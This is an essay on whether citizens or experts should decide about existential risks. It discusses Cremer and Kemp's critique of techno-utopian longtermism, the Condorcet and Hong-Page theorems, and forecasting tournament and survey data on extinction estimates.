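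Poorer countries are the most exposed to AI's consequences and have had the least say in the rules, according to IT-Online. The UN has responded by giving every government an equal seat. In Geneva, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could turn a "performative seat at the table" into real power. She replied that agreement among 193 states is almost impossible (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Poorer countries had an equal voice in that meeting, but it couldn't bind anyone. They had no voice in the accord, which was between one government and six American companies, or in the dialogue on superintelligence, which has two members.

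The UN system also launched an AI for Good Global Commission that week. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but no one from civil society or universities. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who sits on the UN's scientific panel, signed an open letter of protest. She told Stokel-Walker that governments were no doubt doing their best, but that organisations working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from those harmed by AI.

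## The case for public deliberation

Experts, donors and governments make decisions for people, most of whom never hear about them. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that the people who would bear a risk to humanity should deliberate about it and help decide whether to take it. They first criticise the field's founding ideas, because they think those ideas answer questions the public has never had a chance to discuss.

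### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call this cluster of ideas the "techno-utopian approach" and find its clearest statement in Bostrom's papers. It combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think it is worth exploring ways of living beyond the present human form, for instance as enhanced people or as minds running on computers, because such lives could be longer, richer and happier. Total utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, no matter who enjoys it or when they live. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever they expect to have the best effects on the far future.

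If, as these beliefs together suggest, future lives could be wonderful and extremely numerous, and each counts as much as a life today, the far future easily outweighs the present. Even on Bostrom's most cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten million would save a billion lives on average. Someone who simply multiplied would rank that level with saving a billion people now alive. Cremer and Kemp don't think most supporters of the approach want to use it to justify atrocities, but they worry that somebody else might, as Stalin used Marx's ideas.

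The approach also affects which precautions people favor. Anyone who counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe has a reason not to halt technology, even when it is dangerous. Existential risk researchers often recommend "differential technological development" instead, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. For example, Cremer and Kemp report that Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, considers AI the biggest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years but recommends research into AI that shares human goals, rather than delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control.

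### How unusual are these values?

Cremer and Kemp think that few people hold all three beliefs. In a survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association surveyed in 2007, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp add that Bostrom's definition puts extinction in a nuclear war in the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress, which many people would probably find strange.

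The survey figures are weak evidence of public opinion. Philosophers are a poor guide to what other people believe, and the membership of a transhumanist association doesn't show how many outsiders would agree with it. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many would, and they accept that an unpopular view may be correct. They object that a field concerned with all of humanity relies on one uncommon view when moral philosophers can't agree on which theory is true.

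Cremer and Kemp think this matters because the field has influence. Existential risks appear in a report by the UN Secretary-General on the organisation's future, and as British prime minister, Boris Johnson referred to Ord. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the field is an elite as the political theorist Hélène Landemore defines one, which is a group that has the power to make decisions and whose members are unlikely to be chosen by a random draw from the population.

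### "Potential" and the Long Reflection

Ord defines an existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. This definition seems to avoid the problem, because readers can fill in "potential" with their own values. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level, which he calls existential security, and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient, collective discussion of what its potential is. Under this plan, nobody has to settle the largest questions of value now.

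Cremer and Kemp object that putting existential security before the Long Reflection gets the order wrong. Nobody can know that humanity has reached existential security without knowing which risks are existential. That depends on what humanity's potential is, which the Long Reflection is meant to work out. Cremer and Kemp accept a partial answer, which is that people can agree to prevent some catastrophes without agreeing on an ideal society. Almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could rule out many good futures.

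That answer fails when safety requires giving up something people value. If a government could remove hazard A, the 1% risk of extinction, only by permanently freezing technology, it would have to decide whether to do so before the Long Reflection began, and people reflecting later couldn't undo the decision. Ord writes that once humanity is safe, "we will have time to think". Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" is, since a transhumanist and a critic of technology would disagree about what counts as safe.

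Cremer and Kemp also think an abstract definition can hide values. Bostrom says he is aiming for technological maturity, so readers who don't share that aim can discount his conclusions. Ord's wording is more neutral, but they find the same aim behind it. The last chapter of Ord's book dwells on expansion into space, and he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. His wording also doesn't specify how much potential a disaster must destroy, or how likely it must be, to qualify, so two people who agree on the facts could classify the same event differently.

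One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is unconvincing. They say it is unclear why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should abhor a long future without industry. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that he would abhor a future in which 48.6% of infants and children died. Another replied, correctly, that some moral codes would tolerate such a future and others would not. But parents with very different values dread losing a child, so people don't have to be techno-utopians to want modern medicine. Cremer and Kemp's case is stronger for a future that keeps medicine and farming but never settles space or creates digital minds.

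They propose that scientists study what could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction, and how likely each is. The ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and which forms of society are worth having would be treated separately. This would at least prevent a common mistake. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although his definition also covers disasters that people survive.

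### Three reasons for democracy

Even if researchers separate facts from values cleanly, someone still has to decide which risks are worth taking. Cremer and Kemp want citizens to make that decision. Like Landemore, they define democracy as rule by many people who think differently, have equal power, deliberate, and then combine their preferences, for instance by majority vote. Deliberative assemblies would examine the policies researchers recommend, and a wider pool of citizens would have to approve them.

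One argument for public deliberation is that the future of humanity is a common project. Researchers who say they are protecting the whole species need a compelling argument for ignoring what its members want. This argument doesn't require the public to be wise, so it does little to show who should estimate probabilities. It does support giving the public a say in what counts as a catastrophe and how much risk is acceptable.

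Another reason is that voters block extreme measures. Cremer and Kemp think ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a minuscule improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia. They cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons, and research that links women's suffrage to less violent conflict.

A public veto would also block some good measures. Suppose experts approve 10% of harmful measures and 90% of beneficial ones, while the public, judging independently, approves 30% and 70%. If both must agree, 3% of the harmful measures pass instead of 10%, and 63% of the beneficial ones pass instead of 90%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the harmful measures would do compared with how much good the beneficial ones would do.

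Caution about one danger can also increase another. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that citizens are far too risk-averse about nuclear power, and take this as evidence that the public doesn't ignore catastrophes. But a country that rejects nuclear power and burns more coal accepts a different risk. Frightened voters may demand extreme measures, including emergency powers, instead of blocking them. The veto is most useful against plans that require living people to suffer for a distant gain.

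Their boldest argument is that if there is a right path for humanity, democratic procedures have the best chance of finding it. They rely on Landemore, whose arguments for democracy, one about voting and one about deliberation, are both based on mathematical results.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The result about voting comes from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), he used it in the early days of modern democracy to argue that a decision is more likely to be correct if more people take part. In the modern version given in *More, better or different?* (2024), an odd number of people, n, vote independently, and each has the same probability p of voting for the correct verdict. If p is above ½ but below 1, the probability that the majority is correct rises with n and approaches 1.

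With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right (0.55³ = 0.166) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 0.408), so it is right about 57% of the time. Larger groups do much better, but if each voter is right only 45% of the time, larger groups do much worse:

| Number of voters | Majority correct if each is right 55% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 45% of the time |
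|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The outcome therefore depends on whether voters are more likely to be right than wrong, and they have no track record on extinction to check. In *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Romaniega Sancho (2021) concluded that, without evidence about the voters, the claim that a large majority is competent "will fail almost surely". Evidence that voters do better than chance would change this, so the result warns against assuming competence but doesn't prove that voters lack it. He proposes giving everyone at least one vote and giving more weight to people who reason better. For existential risk, somebody would have to design the test of good reasoning, and choosing that person would raise the same question as choosing the experts.

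Competence can also improve. *More, better or different?* emphasises that committee members usually have time to learn before they vote. If a week of briefings can raise each member's chance of being right from 55% to 60%, a panel of 25 will do about as well as a group of 101 who vote without preparation and are each right 55% of the time.

But a briefing can give everyone the same false belief. Suppose 101 people listen to one adviser, who is reliable on three questions out of four. Each listener has a 65% chance of voting correctly when the adviser is reliable and a 25% chance otherwise, or 55% overall. The majority is right only about 75% of the time, because it is almost always wrong when the adviser is unreliable. If the listeners voted independently, each with the same 55% chance, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. Adding more listeners can't raise the figure for the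 briefed group above 75%.

The theorem also assumes that one option really is better. If people disagree because they have different values, there may be no correct verdict to find. Condorcet also discovered that with three or more options, a majority may not have a consistent preference. Suppose three citizens rank three hazards for funding. One puts AI first, then pandemics, then nuclear war. Another puts pandemics first, then nuclear war, then AI. The last puts nuclear war first, then AI, then pandemics. Two of the three rank AI above pandemics, two rank pandemics above nuclear war, and two rank nuclear war above AI. If they vote on two hazards at a time and drop the loser, whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the winner.

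### Why different guesses help

When people average their guesses about a quantity, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the diversity of the guesses. Diversity here means the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average.

Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 4, 8 and 15. Their average is 9, so the group's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 36, 4 and 25, with an average of 21.67. The squared distances from 9 are 25, 1 and 36, with an average of 20.67. The difference between these two averages is 1, which equals the group's squared error. The group did better than any of its members because the low guesses and the high one mostly cancelled out.

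Landemore infers that differences among voters matter as much as their individual ability, and that one more unit of either reduces the group's error by the same amount. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) calls this a serious mistake, because changing the guesses generally changes both at once. If the third person guesses 30 instead of 15, diversity rises from 20.67 to 130.67, but the average individual error rises more, from 21.67 to 146.67, so the group's error rises from 1 to 16.

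The formula also shows why shared mistakes are dangerous. If all three people had guessed 6 higher, at 10, 14 and 21, their diversity would still be 20.67 but the group's squared error would be 25. Someone who doesn't know the truth can measure only the diversity. If forecasters put the risk of extinction at 1%, 5% and 30%, a reader can see that they disagree but not whether their errors cancel out.

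### Hong and Page's theorem

The argument for deliberation rests on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 and summed up as "diversity trumps ability". In *Making the Difference* (2007), Page explains that people with different tools can achieve more by combining them than highly able individuals do. Cremer and Kemp cite the theorem as showing that a diverse group will be more accurate than a less diverse one, even if its members are individually less accurate.

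An example from Romaniega shows how this can happen. A group is looking for the best of four options, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Each solver starts from some option and either moves to a better one or gets stuck:

| Starting option | Solver A reaches | Solver B reaches | Solver C reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
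| Average | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

A is the best individual, but a team of copies of A still averages 75, because every copy gets stuck at 50. A and B together always reach 100. Starting from 25, for example, A moves to 50, B moves to 75 and A moves to 100.

Two weaker people can outperform the best one if they get stuck in different places. In this example, B and C together reach 75 from each of the three lower options and average 81.25, which is higher than A's average. The theorem measures performance by average value, so by that measure Romaniega is wrong to say that a group without A can't outperform A here.

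The general theorem needs these assumptions:

1. All solvers value the options in the same way, one option is best, and no two are equally good.
2. No solver ever makes things worse, and nobody improves on their own first attempt.
3. No solver finds the best option from every starting point.
4. For every other option, at least one solver can move on from it.
5. One solver has a higher average than all the others.
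6. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.
7. Organisers can draw as many copies of each solver as they like.

Under these conditions, a randomly drawn team will outperform an equally large team of the best individuals from another random pool, provided the team and the pool are large enough. In a large enough pool, the best individuals are all copies of the top solver, so a team of them does no better than one of them alone.

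Landemore describes the result as remarkably counterintuitive, because it seems to favour a random group of people who think differently over "a bunch of Einsteins". She argues that politics keeps producing problems nobody can foresee, so nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking will help. She concludes that the easiest way to get enough diversity is to include everyone. Where that is impractical, she would replace elected representatives with people chosen by lot.

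### Thompson, Romaniega and the defenders

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". She found that their published theorem was false because it lacked the condition that no two options are equally good. In her counterexample, two options tie for second place. One solver moves the group from one to the other, another moves it back, and no solver can get from either to the best option.

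Landemore cites a reply by Daniel Kuehn, who says that a simple tie-breaking rule fixes the problem, since shoppers don't get stuck when they like apples and oranges equally. Romaniega answers that the rule would pick one of the tied options and the group would still never find the best option. Page replied that Thompson's example breaks his condition that, for any option short of the best, some solver can find a better one. This condition does rescue the theorem, but Romaniega objects that it isn't the one Page had stated in his book and that it makes the result obvious. If someone can always improve on the current answer, and nobody ever makes it worse, the group is bound to reach the best one.

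He also denies that the theorem supports the advice people draw from it. Hong and Page describe an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between the 20 who scored highest and 20 picked at random. The theorem doesn't cover this case. Its random team can be as large as necessary to include the people it needs, possibly including the best individual, while its team of top performers is one person repeated, so adding members doesn't improve it.

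To show how much depends on the assumptions, Romaniega proves his own theorem, in which ability beats diversity. His diverse group has one member who can make one option worse, and the group stops when two members keep undoing each other's changes. His able group has no such member. He builds the conclusion into the assumptions just as much as Hong and Page do, and he says he doesn't think his theorem has any social content.

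Landemore treats the model as a standard for judging real democracies, not a description of how they work. She assumes that citizens on average reach some minimum level of competence. She also thinks deliberation filters out bad reasoning, so an ill-informed participant may delay a good decision but won't spoil it. Romaniega replies that she has to show this and can't just assume it. He is right about the logic, but experiments are needed to find out how well real groups filter out bad reasoning.

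### Questions nobody can check

Even the corrected theorem applies only when people can recognise a better answer, which participants in a deliberation can often do. If a citizen points out that an assessment ignores a hazard or leaves out a group of victims, the specialists can see that she is right, even though none of them thought of it. This is how outsiders improved the questions about nuclear waste in Nevada and Washington state. The theorem's account of people getting stuck in different places fits such cases quite well.

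However, if a group discusses the probability of extinction and raises its estimate from 5% to 20%, nobody can tell whether the new estimate is closer to the truth. The group may have found a good argument or followed a confident speaker. The theorem relies mainly on the assumption that nobody makes things worse, and that assumption has no support in this case.

So the mathematics supports including people with different training and sources, and asking for their estimates before they hear one another's, but it doesn't establish that democracies find the right path more often than anyone else. An organiser could follow this policy with a panel made up entirely of specialists. The mathematics also supports having lay people help list hazards and victims, where they can contribute something recognisably useful. Romaniega accepts that diversity is an important factor in good judgement, among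 others. None of these theorems applies when citizens choose between values, so there the case for democracy has to rest on the argument from a common project.

### Does anyone hold the techno-utopian view?

Before Cremer and Kemp published their critique of the field, some readers told them that there was no techno-utopian approach, or that it certainly wasn't dominant. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that no single author has to match exactly, much as people talk about capitalism although capitalist countries differ. They support the claim of dominance with citation counts. By their count, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had a total of 1,046 citations by May 2021, while the alternative framework that Liu and colleagues published in 2018 had 24.

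Bostrom's papers have had many more years to be cited than later work, and scholars also cite work they reject, as Cremer and Kemp do here. The citations show that his definition is influential, but not that most researchers accept the philosophy behind it. An ideal type is also hard to refute, because those who use it can treat any researcher who rejects one of the three beliefs as a variation on the type. Surveying researchers about each belief separately would give better evidence. Still, if agencies and donors use Bostrom's definition, its values affect their priorities, even if few of them would endorse those values.

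Cremer and Kemp wrote that it was unclear why differential technological development would work better than outright bans, but they did not give the case for it. A forum commenter who thought their description was accurate complained that they had ignored the approach's defenders. Cremer answered that the idea has little peer-reviewed support for something so central to policy, and that the paper was meant to list open questions, much like a research agenda. The lack of peer-reviewed support is a fair reason to doubt the idea, but Cremer and Kemp's own evidence for bans is also thin, consisting largely of the treaty against hostile weather modification.

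### Concern about extinction without the philosophy

People don't have to accept any of the three beliefs to worry about human extinction. Even counting only the eight billion people now alive, cutting a risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives on average. Anyone willing to spend $1 million to save one life should therefore be willing to spend up to $8 trillion on that reduction.

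Cremer and Kemp deny that most moral theories support strong longtermism, but they agree that many give reasons to prevent extinction. Pointing this out is therefore not a strong objection to their paper. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future lives.

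Whether people count future lives affects which risks they prioritize. For example, one risk might be a 1% chance of extinction, and another a 20% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, from which the survivors recover. If only people now alive count, the expected deaths are 80 million from the first and 160 million from the second, so the disaster deserves more attention. Someone who adds 10¹⁶ future lives will rank extinction far higher.

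### People who can't vote yet

The commenter also objected that Cremer and Kemp never mention how hard it is to include future generations in a democracy. Present voters could enjoy the benefits of a dangerous technology and leave the danger to people born later. In her reply, Cremer defended the paper's breadth and purpose but did not address this point, and he raised it again.

Present and future people often want the same thing. A hazard with a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year has about a 4% chance of doing so within 40 years, when many of today's voters will still be alive. Even voters who care only about themselves therefore have good reason to reduce it. The interests of present and future people conflict when prevention is expensive now and the danger begins a century later. A selfish majority would then do nothing, and deliberation would help only if it made people less selfish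 or more aware of their descendants.

Cremer and Kemp report that citizens often become more concerned and more willing to act after engaging with a subject. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching policy changes, including laws against ecocide, the severe destruction of ecosystems. But climate change already affects the people in those assemblies and will affect their children, so their recommendations are weaker evidence of how citizens would treat people born in 500 years.

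Experts and donors have no mandate from future people either. A longtermist foundation may care about future people more than the average voter does, but it decides for itself what they would want. It may picture them as digital minds spread across the galaxy, while an assembly might picture them as farmers on a healthy planet. Neither the foundation nor the assembly can ask future people what they want, and a mistake by either could be permanent.

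## Can members of the public judge remote catastrophes?

Members of an assembly on human extinction would have to estimate how likely a disaster is, or at least recognise a good estimate. They would also have to judge how bad the disaster would be and how much risk of it is tolerable. People can be poor at estimating and still know what matters to them. A patient who has no idea how often an operation goes wrong may know whether she would accept a 5% chance of paralysis to be free of pain.

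### The persuasion tournament

The most thorough test of forecasts about extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. Superforecasters are generalists with an excellent record on questions that resolve within about two years.

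Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. They also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. The median answers were:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Graduates |
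|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |

Experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and superforecasters gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear war (0.55%) was about seven times the superforecasters' (0.074%), a ratio almost as large as the one for AI.

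Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if they had looked for support for what they already believed, knowing that nobody could soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

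Some participants blamed the tournament's format. They argued in comment threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. Live conversation might have worked better, so the tournament doesn't prove that discussion can't resolve the disagreement.

The experts were not a neutral sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, though knowledge of AI gives little insight into missile command. They may generally see the world as fragile, or they may think that AI makes the other dangers worse.

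### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

A follow-up survey makes it hard to believe that lay people judge the risk about as well as specialists, even though the graduates' 5% is close to the experts' 6%. The researchers gave the same graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X" for each danger. Their median estimate for human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

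It is unclear how much of the drop came from the examples and how much from using odds instead of percentages. Either way, people who had a real estimate in mind would not have changed it that much. Respondents probably picked a number that looked small on the scale they were given.

One of the institute's employees argued that experts may be less susceptible because many of them had thought about the numbers beforehand. A critic replied that the effect on experts could still be large. If the odds format lowered their answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 6% would become about 1 in 17,000. The institute didn't run this test on the tournament's participants, so nobody knows how much their answers would change.

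In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) also asked for percentages. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent said 15%. In one experiment, some Americans first had a 10–15 minute lesson on multiplying an event's probability by its consequences. Their median estimate was 5%, compared with 12% for people who had no lesson, although the lesson didn't cover how likely extinction is.

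### Scores on nearer questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the organisers could check who had been right, which the Delphi study of AI risks did not attempt. Experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

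Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, as expected from the mathematics of averaging.

Experts also tended to expect faster change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on some subjects and less on others. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. But experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50.

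These scores don't help to choose between 1% and 6%, because participants who did well on the near-term questions were no more likely to hold one view of the long-term risks than another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May, of AI forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public. Its public sample is weighted to resemble the US population but consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. The public expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks in 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was three-hour tasks. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model passed that mark on 8 May, before the survey closed, and was already close to the experts' forecast of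 3.4 hours.

Members of the public also barely changed their views on how important AI would be by 2040, while superforecasters raised theirs considerably over nine months. Only 42% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. These questions were not about extinction, and the answers about benefits depend partly on what people want from life. But judging by the questions with factual answers, lay people seem to have followed the technology less closely.

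### When nobody can keep score

Humanity's survival until 2100 would be only weak evidence about who was right about extinction. Someone who now gives equal credence to the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6% should then raise her credence in the 1% figure from 50% to only about 51%. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good substitutes for it are hard to find.

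The public did much worse than specialists on questions whose answers could be checked, and specialists understand the mechanisms better. Lay people therefore have good reason to listen to experts about the causes of a disaster, but much less reason to accept any particular probability they give.

Officials can check whether a decision depends on the dispute. If they consider a missed disaster 24 times as bad as a false alarm, they should act when the probability of disaster is above 4%, so they should act on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. If they consider a missed disaster 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%, and they should act on either estimate. When the decision does depend on the dispute, how cautious to be is a question of values, which members of the public may be able to answer.

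### Extinction and near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He disagreed, because only the war that kills everyone destroys the whole future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction, using 80% instead of 99% so that recovery would seem more plausible. They asked people to rank the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which of the two steps was worse. The table shows how many of them chose the step from 80% to 100%, which would make extinction uniquely bad:

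| Version of the question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80% of them causes 6.4 billion deaths, and one that kills everyone causes 1.6 billion more. To think the step from 80% to 100% is worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%, someone has to value the future lost through extinction at more than 4.8 billion present lives. Most people who read the plain version apparently didn't value it that highly, or didn't think about the future at all.

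Schubert and colleagues favour the explanation that people neglect the future, and the effect of the reminder supports it. But half the British respondents still didn't find extinction uniquely bad after being told to consider the long term. The version with a happy future also relied on an outcome nobody can guarantee. In a separate survey, Americans expected the future to be about as good as the present, and someone who expects that may reasonably think less would be lost through extinction.

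The answers, like the probability estimates, changed a lot with the wording, but the changes in the answers are easier to defend. One in twenty and 5% are the same number, so a person's estimate should not depend on which she sees. Being told that the future would have no war or depression, however, is new information that should affect how bad she thinks it would be to lose that future. Even the reminder gave people a relevant reason they might have overlooked.

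The team put the plain question to people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause, and 86% of those with the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. Only 28 people answered that version, and the team recruited the group partly through an effective altruism newsletter. Still, this result is better evidence that people who work on existential risk have unusual values than the surveys of philosophers and transhumanists are. If they set the priorities alone, they will probably give more weight to the difference between extinction and near-extinction than the public would.

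### What people would put first

Newer research by Coleman and colleagues confirms that most people think extinction would be bad. Among their American and Chinese respondents, 66–70% thought so, 6–9% thought it would be good, and the rest were neutral. They didn't repeat the comparison with near-extinction, so the main replications of that result are still those the original team ran with Americans and Oxford students.

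They also found that people's priorities depend on how the question is asked. When they asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, without listing any other issues, 63% agreed. When they asked another group to rank it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

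The median American said the chance of extinction this century would have to be 30% before preventing it became the top priority, six times the median estimate of the actual risk. Asking first about a danger to a city of one million people lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change how people chose between preventing extinction and improving things such as healthcare or education. A lesson on probabilities and consequences did not change those choices either.

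These results seem to reflect more than an arithmetic error that a lesson could correct. People may think they owe more to those suffering now, or may doubt that governments could do much to prevent extinction. They may also have found the lesson hard to apply. Coleman and colleagues can't tell which of these explanations apply, but an assembly might find out by asking its members for their reasons.

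### What discussion does to opinions

A deliberative poll is designed to show what people would think if they knew more. The organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefings and time with experts in small groups, and then repeat the survey. Ideally they also question people who didn't take part, to check whether opinions changed for other reasons.

Several projects since 2023 have brought the public into discussions of AI. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, mentions a civic assembly in Snohomish County, panels in Utah, and Meta's work with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which he took part as a Meta employee. Much of this work concerns ordinary products. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford asked about 1,500 people in four countries how chatbots should behave, which is a very different question from how much extinction risk they would tolerate.

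Rose argues that public deliberation improves policy and restores trust, but he doesn't report how participants' knowledge changed. His main figure is that trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, after it adopted new digital tools for consulting citizens. Taiwan also had great success against Covid-19 in 2020, which may explain some of that increase. Even if consultation made people trust the government more, that wouldn't show they had become better at judging risks.

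A survey from March 2026 does deal directly with extinction. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put objections to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement.

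The hour of discussion raised support by at most three percentage points, a net change of two people. Support afterward was 26 points higher than in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% of whom had agreed. But 23 of those points were there before Soares spoke, because people who go to a talk with that title on a weekday evening are already interested in the danger. The comparison with Harvard is also misleading because only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

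The event had a clearer effect on estimates of the risk, which 29 people raised and six lowered. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. This group also gained the most confidence. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and the rest kept theirs the same.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience was self-selected and may have felt some pressure to agree. Their survey didn't test what anyone had learned, so it can't distinguish people who understood a good argument from people who followed a persuasive speaker. Newcomers seem much easier to sway than the veterans of the persuasion tournament. That makes it especially important who briefs a citizens' assembly, because its members will mostly be newcomers.

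### Slovic and Sunstein

Psychologists and lawyers have argued for decades about whether governments should follow public fears or correct them. The psychologist Paul Slovic defended lay people's judgment in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Slovic found that lay people could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked to. But when he asked them about "risk", they also considered whether a hazard could kill many people at once, whether those exposed had a choice, and whether it threatened future generations. He concluded that lay people had a richer idea of risk than experts, who mostly counted deaths.

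The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks many of these disagreements come from mistakes. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that people overestimate dangers they can easily recall, and that strong emotions make them neglect probability. In one experiment he cites, people would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. He wants governments to rely on specialists and cost-benefit analysis to correct these errors, but still to respond to what people value once they have the facts.

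Sunstein has the better case on the probability of extinction. Slovic's respondents could estimate deaths from hazards that kill people every year, but extinction has never happened, and the graduates' answers varied by a factor of 750,000. However, if people fear what they can easily recall, they will tend to neglect a disaster without precedent, so the usual worry about public panic may be misplaced. Sunstein's remedy of having specialists correct the public is also less effective here than usual, because the specialists disagree by a factor of six and can't show who is right.

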